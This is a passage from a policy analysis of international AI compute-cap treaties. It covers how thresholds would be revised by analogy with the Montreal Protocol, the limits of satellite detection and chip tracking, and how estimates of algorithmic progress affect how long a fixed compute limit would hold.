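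*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a still simpler procedure. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold above which the treaty bans AI systems. According to the article on revisions, dangerous AI will need less computation over time as algorithms and prompting techniques improve, and the treaty's summary says that the thresholds will have to come down. Once the parties had negotiated the creation of an international agency, the agency would adjust the thresholds. It could also lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI safely.

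Neither the yearly conference nor the future agency has a voting rule. States are normally bound only by treaty changes they accept, so the original threshold of 10^24 FLOP would probably stand until everyone agreed on a new one. The treaty sends disputes to negotiation "or by other peaceful means", which is a weak procedure for updating a number that Miotti expects to be wrong within a few years. Miotti does settle the direction of change in advance, which the MIRI versions leave open.

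### How the Montreal Protocol changes its numbers

The best working precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its parties had to compare many chemicals, cut their use on a timetable and revise the timetable as the science changed.

The comparison works much like the H100-equivalent. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne of it does relative to a tonne of CFC-11. A country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by that factor and adds up the results within each group. The factor for CFC-115 is 0.6, for example, so 100 tonnes of it count as 60.

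Limits are percentages of a country's own past level. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) set this timetable for methyl chloroform, an industrial solvent:

| From | Allowed consumption, compared with 1989 |
|---|---|
| 1993 | 100% |
| 1995 | 70% |
| 2000 | 30% |
| 2005 | 0% |

At least every four years, the parties assess whether the controls are still adequate. They convene panels of experts in science, technology and economics, who report in time for each assessment but make no decisions. The parties may then change the factors, or the size and timing of the cuts, by a procedure called adjustment.

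Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol*, the secretariat circulates a proposed change at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties make every effort to reach consensus and vote only as a last resort, when the change needs two-thirds of those present and voting. According to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision then binds all parties, normally from six months after they receive formal notice. A government that voted against the change is bound without ratifying it and cannot opt out.

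The second condition on the vote was originally that the two-thirds represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The London Amendment replaced this with a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties. Each group can now block a change, but no single large consumer can. If an AI treaty copied the original rule and weighted votes by computing power, a country with more than half of the world's AI chips could block any cut by itself.

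Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The London Amendment put pressure on holdouts by treating a state as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it had not accepted, which required the other parties to ban trade with that state in that chemical.

### Five rounds in ten years

The 2000 edition of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists changes in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997 and 1999, and the parties made adjustments in each of those years. Nearly all the adjustments tightened the controls. The original text would have halved the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The 1990 adjustments required developed countries to end it by 2000, and the 1992 adjustments moved the date to 1996.

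In 1995 the parties lowered the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a less harmful substitute for CFCs, as *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* records. They cut the part of the cap based on a country's 1989 CFC consumption from 3.1% to 2.8% of that consumption.

That year they also lowered the weighting factor for the pesticide methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. This made almost no difference to the amount allowed, because each country's limit was a percentage of its past use, calculated with the same factor. An AI treaty with a fixed limit of 16 H100-equivalents would not have this protection. If the parties raised the B300's conversion factor from 2.3 to 3.5, an owner could keep four B300s unmonitored instead of six, and every change of factor would lead to a dispute about how many chips an owner may keep unmonitored.

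The procedure was quick for a treaty. The first adjustments, agreed in London on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the US Marine Mammal Commission's reprint of *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The adjustments of November 1992 took effect ten months later, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Including the six months' notice before each meeting, a change took at least 14 to 16 months from proposal to effect.

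At the historical rate, AI chips would improve by about 50% in that time, and by a factor of 2 to 2.7 in the two or three years between rounds. A megawatt limit that relied on such rounds alone would always lag far behind the hardware. The Montreal parties met every year, but they could leave long gaps between adjustments because the existing timetable was already cutting consumption. An AI treaty could also schedule cuts in advance and use its meetings to change their pace.

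| Treaty text | Who proposes | Who decides | How fast | If members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body | US and China, by consensus | At once if urgent, for 30 days | Old number stands |
| If Anyone Builds It | Technical secretariat | 15 states, by simple majority | At once if urgent, for 30 days | Majority prevails after 24 hours |
| Miotti | Not stated | Yearly conference, later an agency | Yearly review | Not stated |
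| *Montreal Protocol* | Parties, after expert assessment | Two-thirds, with majorities of developing and other countries | At least a year | Existing timetable continues |

### Where the comparison fails

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell replacements. A refrigerator without CFCs keeps food just as cold, so a tighter limit cost consumers little and opened a market for firms with good substitutes. AI chips also come from a few makers, which helps inspectors count them. But any substitute that did the same calculations would be an AI chip, so a tighter limit on computing power would take away what owners want.

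Conversion factors for ozone-depleting chemicals also need updating less often than those for chips. The damage that a tonne of CFC-11 does to the ozone layer is a physical property, so researchers only have to improve their estimate of it. A chip's conversion factor covers a product that will be out of date in two years, and the next product needs a new factor. The Montreal parties could spend a year preparing to change one number, while a technical body for AI chips would have to publish several a year.

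Countries would also risk more by accepting majority rule in an AI treaty than they did in the Montreal Protocol. No government expected CFCs to decide its rivalry with another, but the United States and China both regard AI as a military asset, and each would suspect that a majority had voted to favor the other. The Montreal voting rule would therefore suit a broad treaty among countries with few chips better than an agreement between the United States and China.

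The London Amendment also created a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs that developing countries faced in complying, and this feature would transfer more easily to an AI agreement. A fund that paid for efficient chips could persuade poorer parties to vote for cuts in a megawatt limit that they would otherwise have reason to oppose.

### Who knows how fast a new chip is

Whoever decides on a limit has to know how much the hardware has improved. Chipmakers know first, because they test a design long before they sell it. AI companies learn next, when they run training jobs and see how much of the advertised speed they get. Governments often learn from a product launch. A technical body that relied on launches would be letting chipmakers choose which figures it saw and when.

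The Montreal Protocol's yearly reporting is too slow for chips. Parties have up to nine months after the end of each year to send their data, so data on a chip sold in January could arrive 21 months later. If efficiency grows 40% a year, the newest chips would by then be 80% more efficient.

The MIRI draft would require faster data collection. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party would submit a register of its large chip clusters, listing the type, number, location and serial numbers of the chips, and would update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to their final data centre. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the technical body would have to approve each transfer.

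The draft doesn't require a maker to report how fast a new chip is, though the technical body needs that information to convert the chip into H100-equivalents. A reporting duty would be easy to add through the transfer rule. The body could refuse to approve shipments of a new model until its maker had declared the chip's speed in every number format, its memory, its links to other chips and its power use, and had supplied samples for testing. Chipmakers want to ship quickly, so they would probably declare early.

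The duty should apply before chips are installed, because a rule about sales would miss chips that are never sold, such as a new generation of TPUs that Google kept for its own data centres.

Companies would object to handing over details of unreleased products, and under this draft they would have good reason, because the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. The Chinese government would see NVIDIA's specifications before launch, and the U.S. government would see Huawei's. Under the If Anyone Builds It version, the agency shares information about declared training runs only if it finds a violation. A similar rule for chip data could let the body publish a single conversion factor for each chip model and keep the test results confidential. But the two governments might not trust a factor they could not check.

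Inspectors can also measure efficiency without relying on chipmakers, by dividing the H100-equivalents on a site's register by the site's power draw. Assuming Epoch AI's estimate of overhead, a 10 MW site full of H100s would hold about 5,900 of them, or 590 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The same site full of B300s would hold about 3,700 chips, or about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt if the treaty counts 8-bit speed. The body could therefore report that efficiency had risen a little over 40%. It should take the figure from the most efficient sites, so that old chips do not lower it.

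That method works only after the new chips are installed. By then the owner has the extra computing power, so declarations before installation and measurements afterwards would both be useful. The measurements would also expose a maker that had understated its chip's speed, because owners would finish declared training runs faster than the chip's conversion factor implied.

### What applies while the parties disagree

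The 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* made a tighter limit the default. The cut in CFCs to 50% of the 1986 level would apply unless two-thirds of the parties present, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Countries that wanted to keep using CFCs therefore had to win a large vote to stop the cut.

The default matters most when either of two parties can block a decision. If efficiency grew 40% a year, a 10 MW limit left unchanged through five years of deadlock would let a site run 53,800 H100-equivalents, up from 10,000. Cutting the limit automatically by 29% a year would prevent that increase, but if efficiency grew only 15% a year, the site could run just 3,700 after five years.

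If the limit stays the same by default, the party with the fastest-improving chips gains by refusing to negotiate. If it falls automatically, a party that wants the strictest possible treaty can gain by refusing to relax it, even when hardware progress has slowed and owners have lost most of the computing power they were promised. But for a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training, cutting too much is a much smaller problem than cutting too little, because the parties can restore a few megawatts later.

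There are good arguments for keeping a limit fixed. A government knows what it has agreed to, a builder can finance a data centre without guessing at future cuts, and nobody has to trust a forecast or a laboratory. A country with less efficient chips would be especially wary of automatic cuts and would probably prefer a limit in H100-equivalents, which would not need to change as hardware improves.

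For a megawatt limit, the parties could narrow the disagreement by making the default depend on measurements. Each side's laboratory would report how much efficiency had risen in the past year, and the limit would fall enough to offset the smaller increase. If one laboratory found 40% and the other 30%, the limit would fall from 10 MW to 7.7 MW, and a site could exceed its intended computing power by about 8% until the parties settled the dispute.

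A party could still cheat by reporting no improvement, so the treaty would need a minimum cut. Suppose the limit had to fall at least 20% a year, enough to offset 25% annual hardware improvement. If hardware actually improved 40% a year, a party that reported no improvement for five years would have at most 17,600 H100-equivalents at the site, compared with 53,800 without the minimum. If hardware improved only 15% a year, the minimum would leave the site with 6,600, and the parties would have to agree on relief. Because of this drawback, negotiators who expected hardware progress to slow soon would want a lower minimum.

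### The case against a powerful technical body

Some people will fear the technical body more than the prospect of limits becoming outdated as hardware improves. Its unelected officials can change numbers that a parliament has ratified. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, warning that "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little or no benefit.

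The incentives of such a body make it likely to lower the limit. People would blame its Director-General for a disaster that a lower limit could have prevented, but few would notice medical research that a lower limit had delayed. An agency created to prevent superintelligence will also tend to treat new chips as security risks.

If the Director-General used the thirty-day power to halve the unmonitored allowance to 8 H100-equivalents, a university with two standard servers of eight H100s would be over the limit that day. The draft gives owners 120 days to move their chips when the treaty starts, but no grace period after an urgent change. The university might pay to move its machines and then find that the Council had let the change lapse. It could complain only through its government, because the dispute procedure is for states.

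Most governments would have little say either. Under the MIRI draft, the Council can amend the whole agreement by consensus, without ratification by the other parties, which may only submit recommendations. France or India would be bound by whatever the United States and China agreed. Scher and colleagues leave open who else might join the Council, but each new member would have a veto, so adding members to make the Council fairer would also slow its decisions.

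Several safeguards would reduce these risks without giving up the ability to act:

- a cap on the size of any urgent change, such as a quarter of the existing limit
- a ban on repeating an urgent change without the Council's approval
- published reasons and data, apart from genuine commercial secrets
- time for owners to comply, except where a prohibited training run is under way
- an independent panel that can hear appeals from owners as well as states

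The treaty could also let experts publish conversion factors for new chips and apply an agreed formula without a vote, since working out how much faster a chip is takes technical skill and leaves fairly little room for politics. The parties should decide for themselves whether 10,000 H100-equivalents have become too dangerous, because that is a political choice.

An emergency power to change the limit for thirty days would suit a sudden discovery that frightened both governments, since both would then want to extend the change. It could not correct for slow growth in chip efficiency, because one government may welcome that growth and decline to extend the cut.

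## What hardware indexing does not solve: smaller facilities and better algorithms

Suppose the review body's figures are accurate and both governments accept them. The power limit on the 10 MW site then falls each year in proportion to chip improvements, so after five years the site still runs 10,000 H100-equivalents. But by then the same computing capacity fits into a much smaller facility, which is harder to find if its owner does not declare it. Developers have also learned to train better models with the same amount of computation.

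### The same computing power on less electricity

In the ten-megawatt example, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 MW at signing but only about 1.9 MW after five years of 40% annual efficiency gains (10 ÷ 1.4^5). Drafters can't avoid this by choosing another unit, because the equipment needed to exceed a limit set in H100-equivalents or total FLOP shrinks just as fast.

Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how quickly this can happen. In September 2026 it had about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. Epoch expects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At the site's average efficiency, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 12 MW in September 2026 and 4.4 MW two years later.

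### How small a site inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a chip-based agreement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the third to fail first as facilities shrink. They judge that outsiders can detect most facilities above roughly 10 MW, mainly by satellite, and that detection gets much harder below that.

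Smaller sites are harder to identify because they look ordinary. A data centre of about 1 MW uses the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital, a hotel or a supermarket, and a 100 kW one fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records also become less useful, since a steady load of 100 kW is typical of many mid-size businesses.

The 10 MW figure rests on a single open analysis, a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are little evidence for a boundary, and none was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real boundary could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might reveal smaller facilities and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect. Still, the 1.9 MW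 site of year five is within the range of sizes the classifier missed.

Koopmanschap and Barten also express the floor as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that conversion will go out of date. Satellites detect cooling equipment, and how much of it a site needs depends on its power draw. With year-five chips, a 10 MW site would hold about 54,000 H100-equivalents, so the computing power that could escape notice at a single site grows every year.

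Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country. Epoch AI has used public sources to look for large facilities, and those it has identified house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that sites below 100 MW could together have significant computing power. Facilities of any size are harder to detect when they are deliberately hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

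How much this matters depends on where the treaty sets its cap on training. At FP8 and 50% utilisation, a developer who wanted to finish a run in 100 days would need about:

- 117,000 H100-equivalents for 10^27 FLOP, or roughly 117 MW
- 11,700 for 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 12 MW
- 117 for 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 120 kW

If efficiency improved 40% a year, a training run at a cap of 10^27 FLOP would remain detectable by satellite for about seven years, until it needed less than 10 MW. A run at a cap of 10^26 FLOP would fall below 10 MW within six months. The MIRI draft bans runs at 10^24 FLOP, which already need far less than 10 MW, so inspectors could enforce the ban only by knowing where the chips are.

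### Following the chips instead of the buildings

If inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building, they only have to search for chips made before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work however small a dangerous facility became, because inspectors would be following individual chips. The supply chain is concentrated enough to make this practical, but governments would have to halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track, and would normally have to refuse to let chips or chipmaking machines leave the monitored system.

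Tracking gets less reliable as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Someone could divert a hundred chips in transit more easily than ten thousand. A secret chip factory is not feasible today but could also become so, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

Chips that already exist are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million might remain unaccounted for after a thorough effort to trace their owners, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. Hardware indexing does not need to adjust for these chips because they will not get faster, but better training methods will let their owners do more with them.

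Inspectors would also monitor how owners use the chips. They could watch sites with tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, they could have the chips switched off. A falling threshold makes this kind of monitoring more expensive without weakening it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Lowering the inspection threshold from 10 MW to 0.1 MW would therefore multiply the candidate sites at least sevenfold.

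Much of the technology is unfinished. Baker and colleagues compare several ways of checking what chips are doing:

| Method | Main advantage | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Most detailed view of what a chip does | Unsolved technical problems; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Some can be fitted to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
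| Power meters and similar sensors, with sample reruns | Can be fitted to existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted computers to analyse the data |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Available now | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress. Whistleblowers and interviews are ready sooner but work best at large sites, since a site with only a handful of staff has few people who could report it. All of these methods could also expose trade secrets or give too much information to too few people.

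### Pairing a power limit with a compute limit

A treaty could cap each site at both 10 MW and 10,000 H100-equivalents, and whichever limit the owner reached first would apply. None of the proposals compared earlier combines the two limits this way.

At signing, an owner whose chips each needed 1 kW of facility power would reach both limits at the same time. An owner of H100s, which need about 1.7 kW each by Epoch's estimate, would reach the power limit first, at about 5,900 chips. An owner of the newest chips in year five would reach the compute limit at 1.9 MW.

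Outsiders can estimate a large building's power but cannot tell which chips it holds. The power limit would therefore let a suspicious government spot a large undeclared site, while the compute limit would be the main constraint at declared sites, where inspectors could check the number and type of chips.

Lowering the power limit by 29% a year to match the compute limit would gain little. The limit would fall from 10 MW to 7.1 MW after one year, and satellites may not be able to check compliance at that level. The parties could instead keep it at 10 MW permanently. Any site above 10 MW would be in violation, and owners of smaller sites would have to register their chips and show that they were within the compute limit.

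The main drawback, as with any power limit, is that it would restrict countries with less efficient chips more, because their sites would reach 10 MW well before 10,000 H100-equivalents. One solution would be to waive the power limit for any site that allowed continuous inspection, leaving only the compute limit. Governments that didn't want inspectors could then keep them out by accepting less computing power.

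### How fast training methods improve

Algorithmic progress comes from better model designs, training procedures and data. A hardware-indexed limit does not adjust for this progress, so the models it permits become more capable every year.

The threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. The figure covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that two other estimates are similar. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed fourfold a year, and an estimate based on the falling price of using AI models was threefold. More recent estimates are higher.

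Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation:

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here *k* is the gain from using more computation, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. The researchers estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The estimates averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose 0.297 a year. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with about one-sixth of the computation, since e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6.

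The result depends heavily on *k*, which is estimated from only twelve models. The first two Llama families give rates of about 5x and 4x a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Across all three, the range is from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the computation needed to match an existing model falls. For each of a series of scores on a standard index, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less computation than any before them. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average that gives more weight to the scores with better data falls about 60-fold. Allowing for other evidence, the author's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

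The two studies measure different things in three respects:

- Ho and colleagues dropped models that they knew developers had distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a larger model. MIRI kept them, because a developer who is catching up can use whatever exists.
- Ho and colleagues estimated how fast methods improve among the best models of the day. MIRI tracked the cheapest model at each level, so an unusually efficient small model counts for a lot.
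- MIRI used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort. Some newer models therefore look cheaper to train partly because they do more computation each time someone uses them.

Copying also gives followers an advantage that leaders lack, because followers know that a result is possible and sometimes how someone achieved it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese developer Qwen as a check. The second came out seven and a half months after the first, took about a tenth of the computation to train and scored higher. But the paper's method is noisy, and one of its trend lines implies that the computation needed fell 30,000-fold in a year.

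Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, argued in the comments on MIRI's post that the 16- to 60-fold range is too high because developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests. He agreed that threefold is too low for catching up. Shah and MIRI's author still made similar forecasts of how much the computation needed to match DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model would fall in the year after its release. Shah expected a 13-fold fall and MIRI's author a 20-fold one.

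| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in computation per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Best models of the day, without distilled ones | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing model, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI review, 2026 | Judgement across all the evidence | 10× | 2–50× |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, in which Anson Ho, the lead author of the 6× estimate, reviews the literature. He warns that his figure might have been different on another day. He also doubts that new algorithms explain most of the gains, since better data probably accounts for much of them. Some innovations also help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older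 design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16.

If many innovations help only in large training runs, a cap on computation would also slow algorithmic progress. That would help the treaty, but the evidence for this comes from very small models.

### Hardware and algorithms together

The indexed 10 MW site has 10,000 H100-equivalents every year, and in 100 days it can perform about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP at FP16. If methods improve sixfold a year, a run of that size two years later would achieve what would take 36 times as much compute with the old methods, or 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That exceeds the 10^27 FLOP at which *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would stop training, even though the site has complied with its limit throughout.

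A developer who only wanted to repeat the original run could use a smaller site. The next table shows the power needed to match that run in the same 100 days if chips become 40% more efficient each year.

| Year | Better chips only | Plus 3× better methods | Plus 6× better methods | Plus 16× better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| 1 | 7.1 MW | 2.4 MW | 1.2 MW | 450 kW |
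| 2 | 5.1 MW | 570 kW | 140 kW | 20 kW |
| 3 | 3.6 MW | 140 kW | 17 kW | 0.9 kW |

The last figure in the table, roughly the power draw of a single chip, is probably wrong. MIRI's steepest lines cover about a year or less, and nobody has shown that the compute needed for a capability can keep falling that fast for three years. But even in the threefold column, the site's power falls from 10 MW to under 1 MW in two years, while better chips alone would only halve it.

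The columns also suit different questions. A negotiator who wants to know how capable the models at a permitted site will become should use the sixfold rate, because distillation cannot take a developer beyond the best existing model. The faster catch-up rates are more relevant if the worry is a hidden copy of today's best model, since today's models are available to distill.

### Is computation the right thing to limit?

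Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in Ansari). Algorithmic progress is one reason such thresholds may fail. Ansari also lists methods that bypass a cap on training altogether: a developer can distil a large model into a cheaper one, or fine-tune a finished model with typically less than 1% of the computation that pre-training took.

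A developer can also let a finished model do far more computation on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model trained below a compute threshold as capable as one trained above it. It adds that this has limits, since a model as good as GPT-4 might not be able to use 100,000 times as much computation. Extending the threshold to cover this computation would be difficult, because the total would then depend on how people used the model.

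A limit on a site's power or H100-equivalents handles this problem better than a cap on training FLOP. The same chips train and run models, so an owner who uses more computation on each answer has less left for other answers or for training. But the limit does not stop someone from using a very capable model on a few important questions.

Most defenders of compute thresholds concede that the thresholds are crude. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls them simple and clean but imprecise, and defends them as a way to select models for closer examination. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) think it is a mistake to ask whether capability thresholds are better, because regulators can use both. Heim and Koessler also see promise in "effective compute", which multiplies the computation used by the gain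 from better methods.

Effective compute is the right quantity to limit in principle, and a treaty could index its limit to it, but someone would have to supply the multiplier for algorithmic progress. With a range of 2 to 50 times a year, the correction after two years could be anywhere between 4 and 2,500. Two rival governments would not agree on a number that uncertain, and they could not resolve the disagreement by testing a chip.

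The defence also works better for regulation than for a ban. If a threshold only decides which models officials examine, they can still examine a dangerous model below it, as the EU can by designating the model. They can also raise the threshold when it catches too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A treaty that bans training above a certain size does not cover smaller models unless its drafters add a separate check.

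### Lowering the limit

The most direct response to better algorithms is to keep lowering the limit. To offset sixfold yearly gains, a limit in H100-equivalents would have to fall 83% a year. A megawatt limit would also have to offset gains in chip efficiency, so it would have to fall 88% a year. If the algorithmic gains were threefold, the cuts would be 67% and 76%. Nobody could run a data centre under such a schedule, so the lower limit would probably have to apply only to training, with inspectors checking that the remaining chips were only running existing models.

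The more serious problem is that the limit soon falls below the smallest power use anyone can detect from outside. The next table shows how long a falling megawatt limit would stay above 10 MW.

| Starting limit | Better chips only | Plus 3× better methods | Plus 6× better methods | Plus 16× better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 6.8 years | 1.6 years | 1.1 years | 9 months |
| 1,000 MW | 13.7 years | 3.2 years | 2.2 years | 18 months |

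Starting with a limit ten times higher gains nine to eighteen months once algorithmic progress is included, but it also permits ten times as much computation at the start. Drafters must either accept more capable models to keep the limit checkable by satellite, or rely on chip tracking and inspectors inside buildings to hold capability constant.

The MIRI draft already relies on both, but its allowance for unmonitored chips has the same problem. Scher and colleagues calculate that if algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring falls by two-thirds each year. Their allowance of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about 5 after one year and to less than one chip after three. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

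### Restricting research

The draft agreement would slow algorithmic progress by prohibiting research that makes general AI models more capable, while still allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Its drafters admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep a long agreement from failing, because developers who cannot get more computation can always turn to better algorithms.

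Steady threefold gains are easier to anticipate than sudden jumps, which worry Scher and colleagues more. The transformer alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold, roughly two years of progress at the average rate. A discovery of that size would have the same effect as raising a limit from 10,000 to 72,000 H100-equivalents, and a technical body might not hear of it for months. A different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start.

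Enforcement would depend on monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to forbidden research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that supervised training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest forbidden research.

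Banning research on algorithms would have considerable drawbacks. Governments would be telling scientists what they may not study and questioning them about their work. The ban might also have to be broader than its drafters want. If better data drives much of the progress, as Epoch's review suggests, a rule about algorithms would not cover that progress unless it also applied to companies that prepare training data, an industry in which at least one firm has passed $1 billion in revenue. Research would also be hard to detect, because it needs no cooling plant that a satellite could find. Koopmanschap and Barten list how much such bans could slow the fall in thresholds as a question for further work.

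### Testing models directly

Governments could instead limit what models can do and test them for dangerous abilities. They would then not need to estimate algorithmic progress, because tests measure a model's abilities regardless of the methods used to build it. Tests would also catch distilled or fine-tuned models.

Model tests have two weaknesses in a treaty. First, the developer has to train the model before anyone can test it, and Scher and colleagues think that is too late for the most dangerous systems, since nobody can reliably predict at what point dangerous abilities will appear. Second, the developer has to submit the model, and a lab that hides its chips will not do that, so tests cannot replace chip tracking. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use, which requires much the same chip monitoring as a compute limit.

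Tests are more useful as evidence for changing a compute limit, and they could play that role in the MIRI draft. With results from supervised runs, the parties would not have to argue over whose estimate of algorithmic progress was right.

### Accepting that a limit only buys time

A government could also keep the limit fixed and treat it as a way to delay AI progress. Ho and colleagues provide a way to estimate how long the delay would last. On their scale, the best models have improved by about 0.55 points a year, and better methods would have added about 0.3 points a year with computation held fixed. Under a fixed limit, progress would therefore continue at a little over half its recent speed.

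At the recent pace, the best models would gain 1.65 points in three years, about three times the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If computation were frozen, the same gain would take five and a half years, so the limit would delay it by about two and a half years. That figure is very uncertain because estimates of the gain from better methods range from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year. The delay would be about four months at the high end of that range and more than thirteen years at the low end.

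The delay could be longer than the central estimate if algorithmic progress depends on scale, or if researchers need large experiments to learn which ideas work. It could be shorter if AI systems take over more of the research. The estimate also depends on everyone complying, and a hidden project to match the first year's models would need less power and fewer chips every year.
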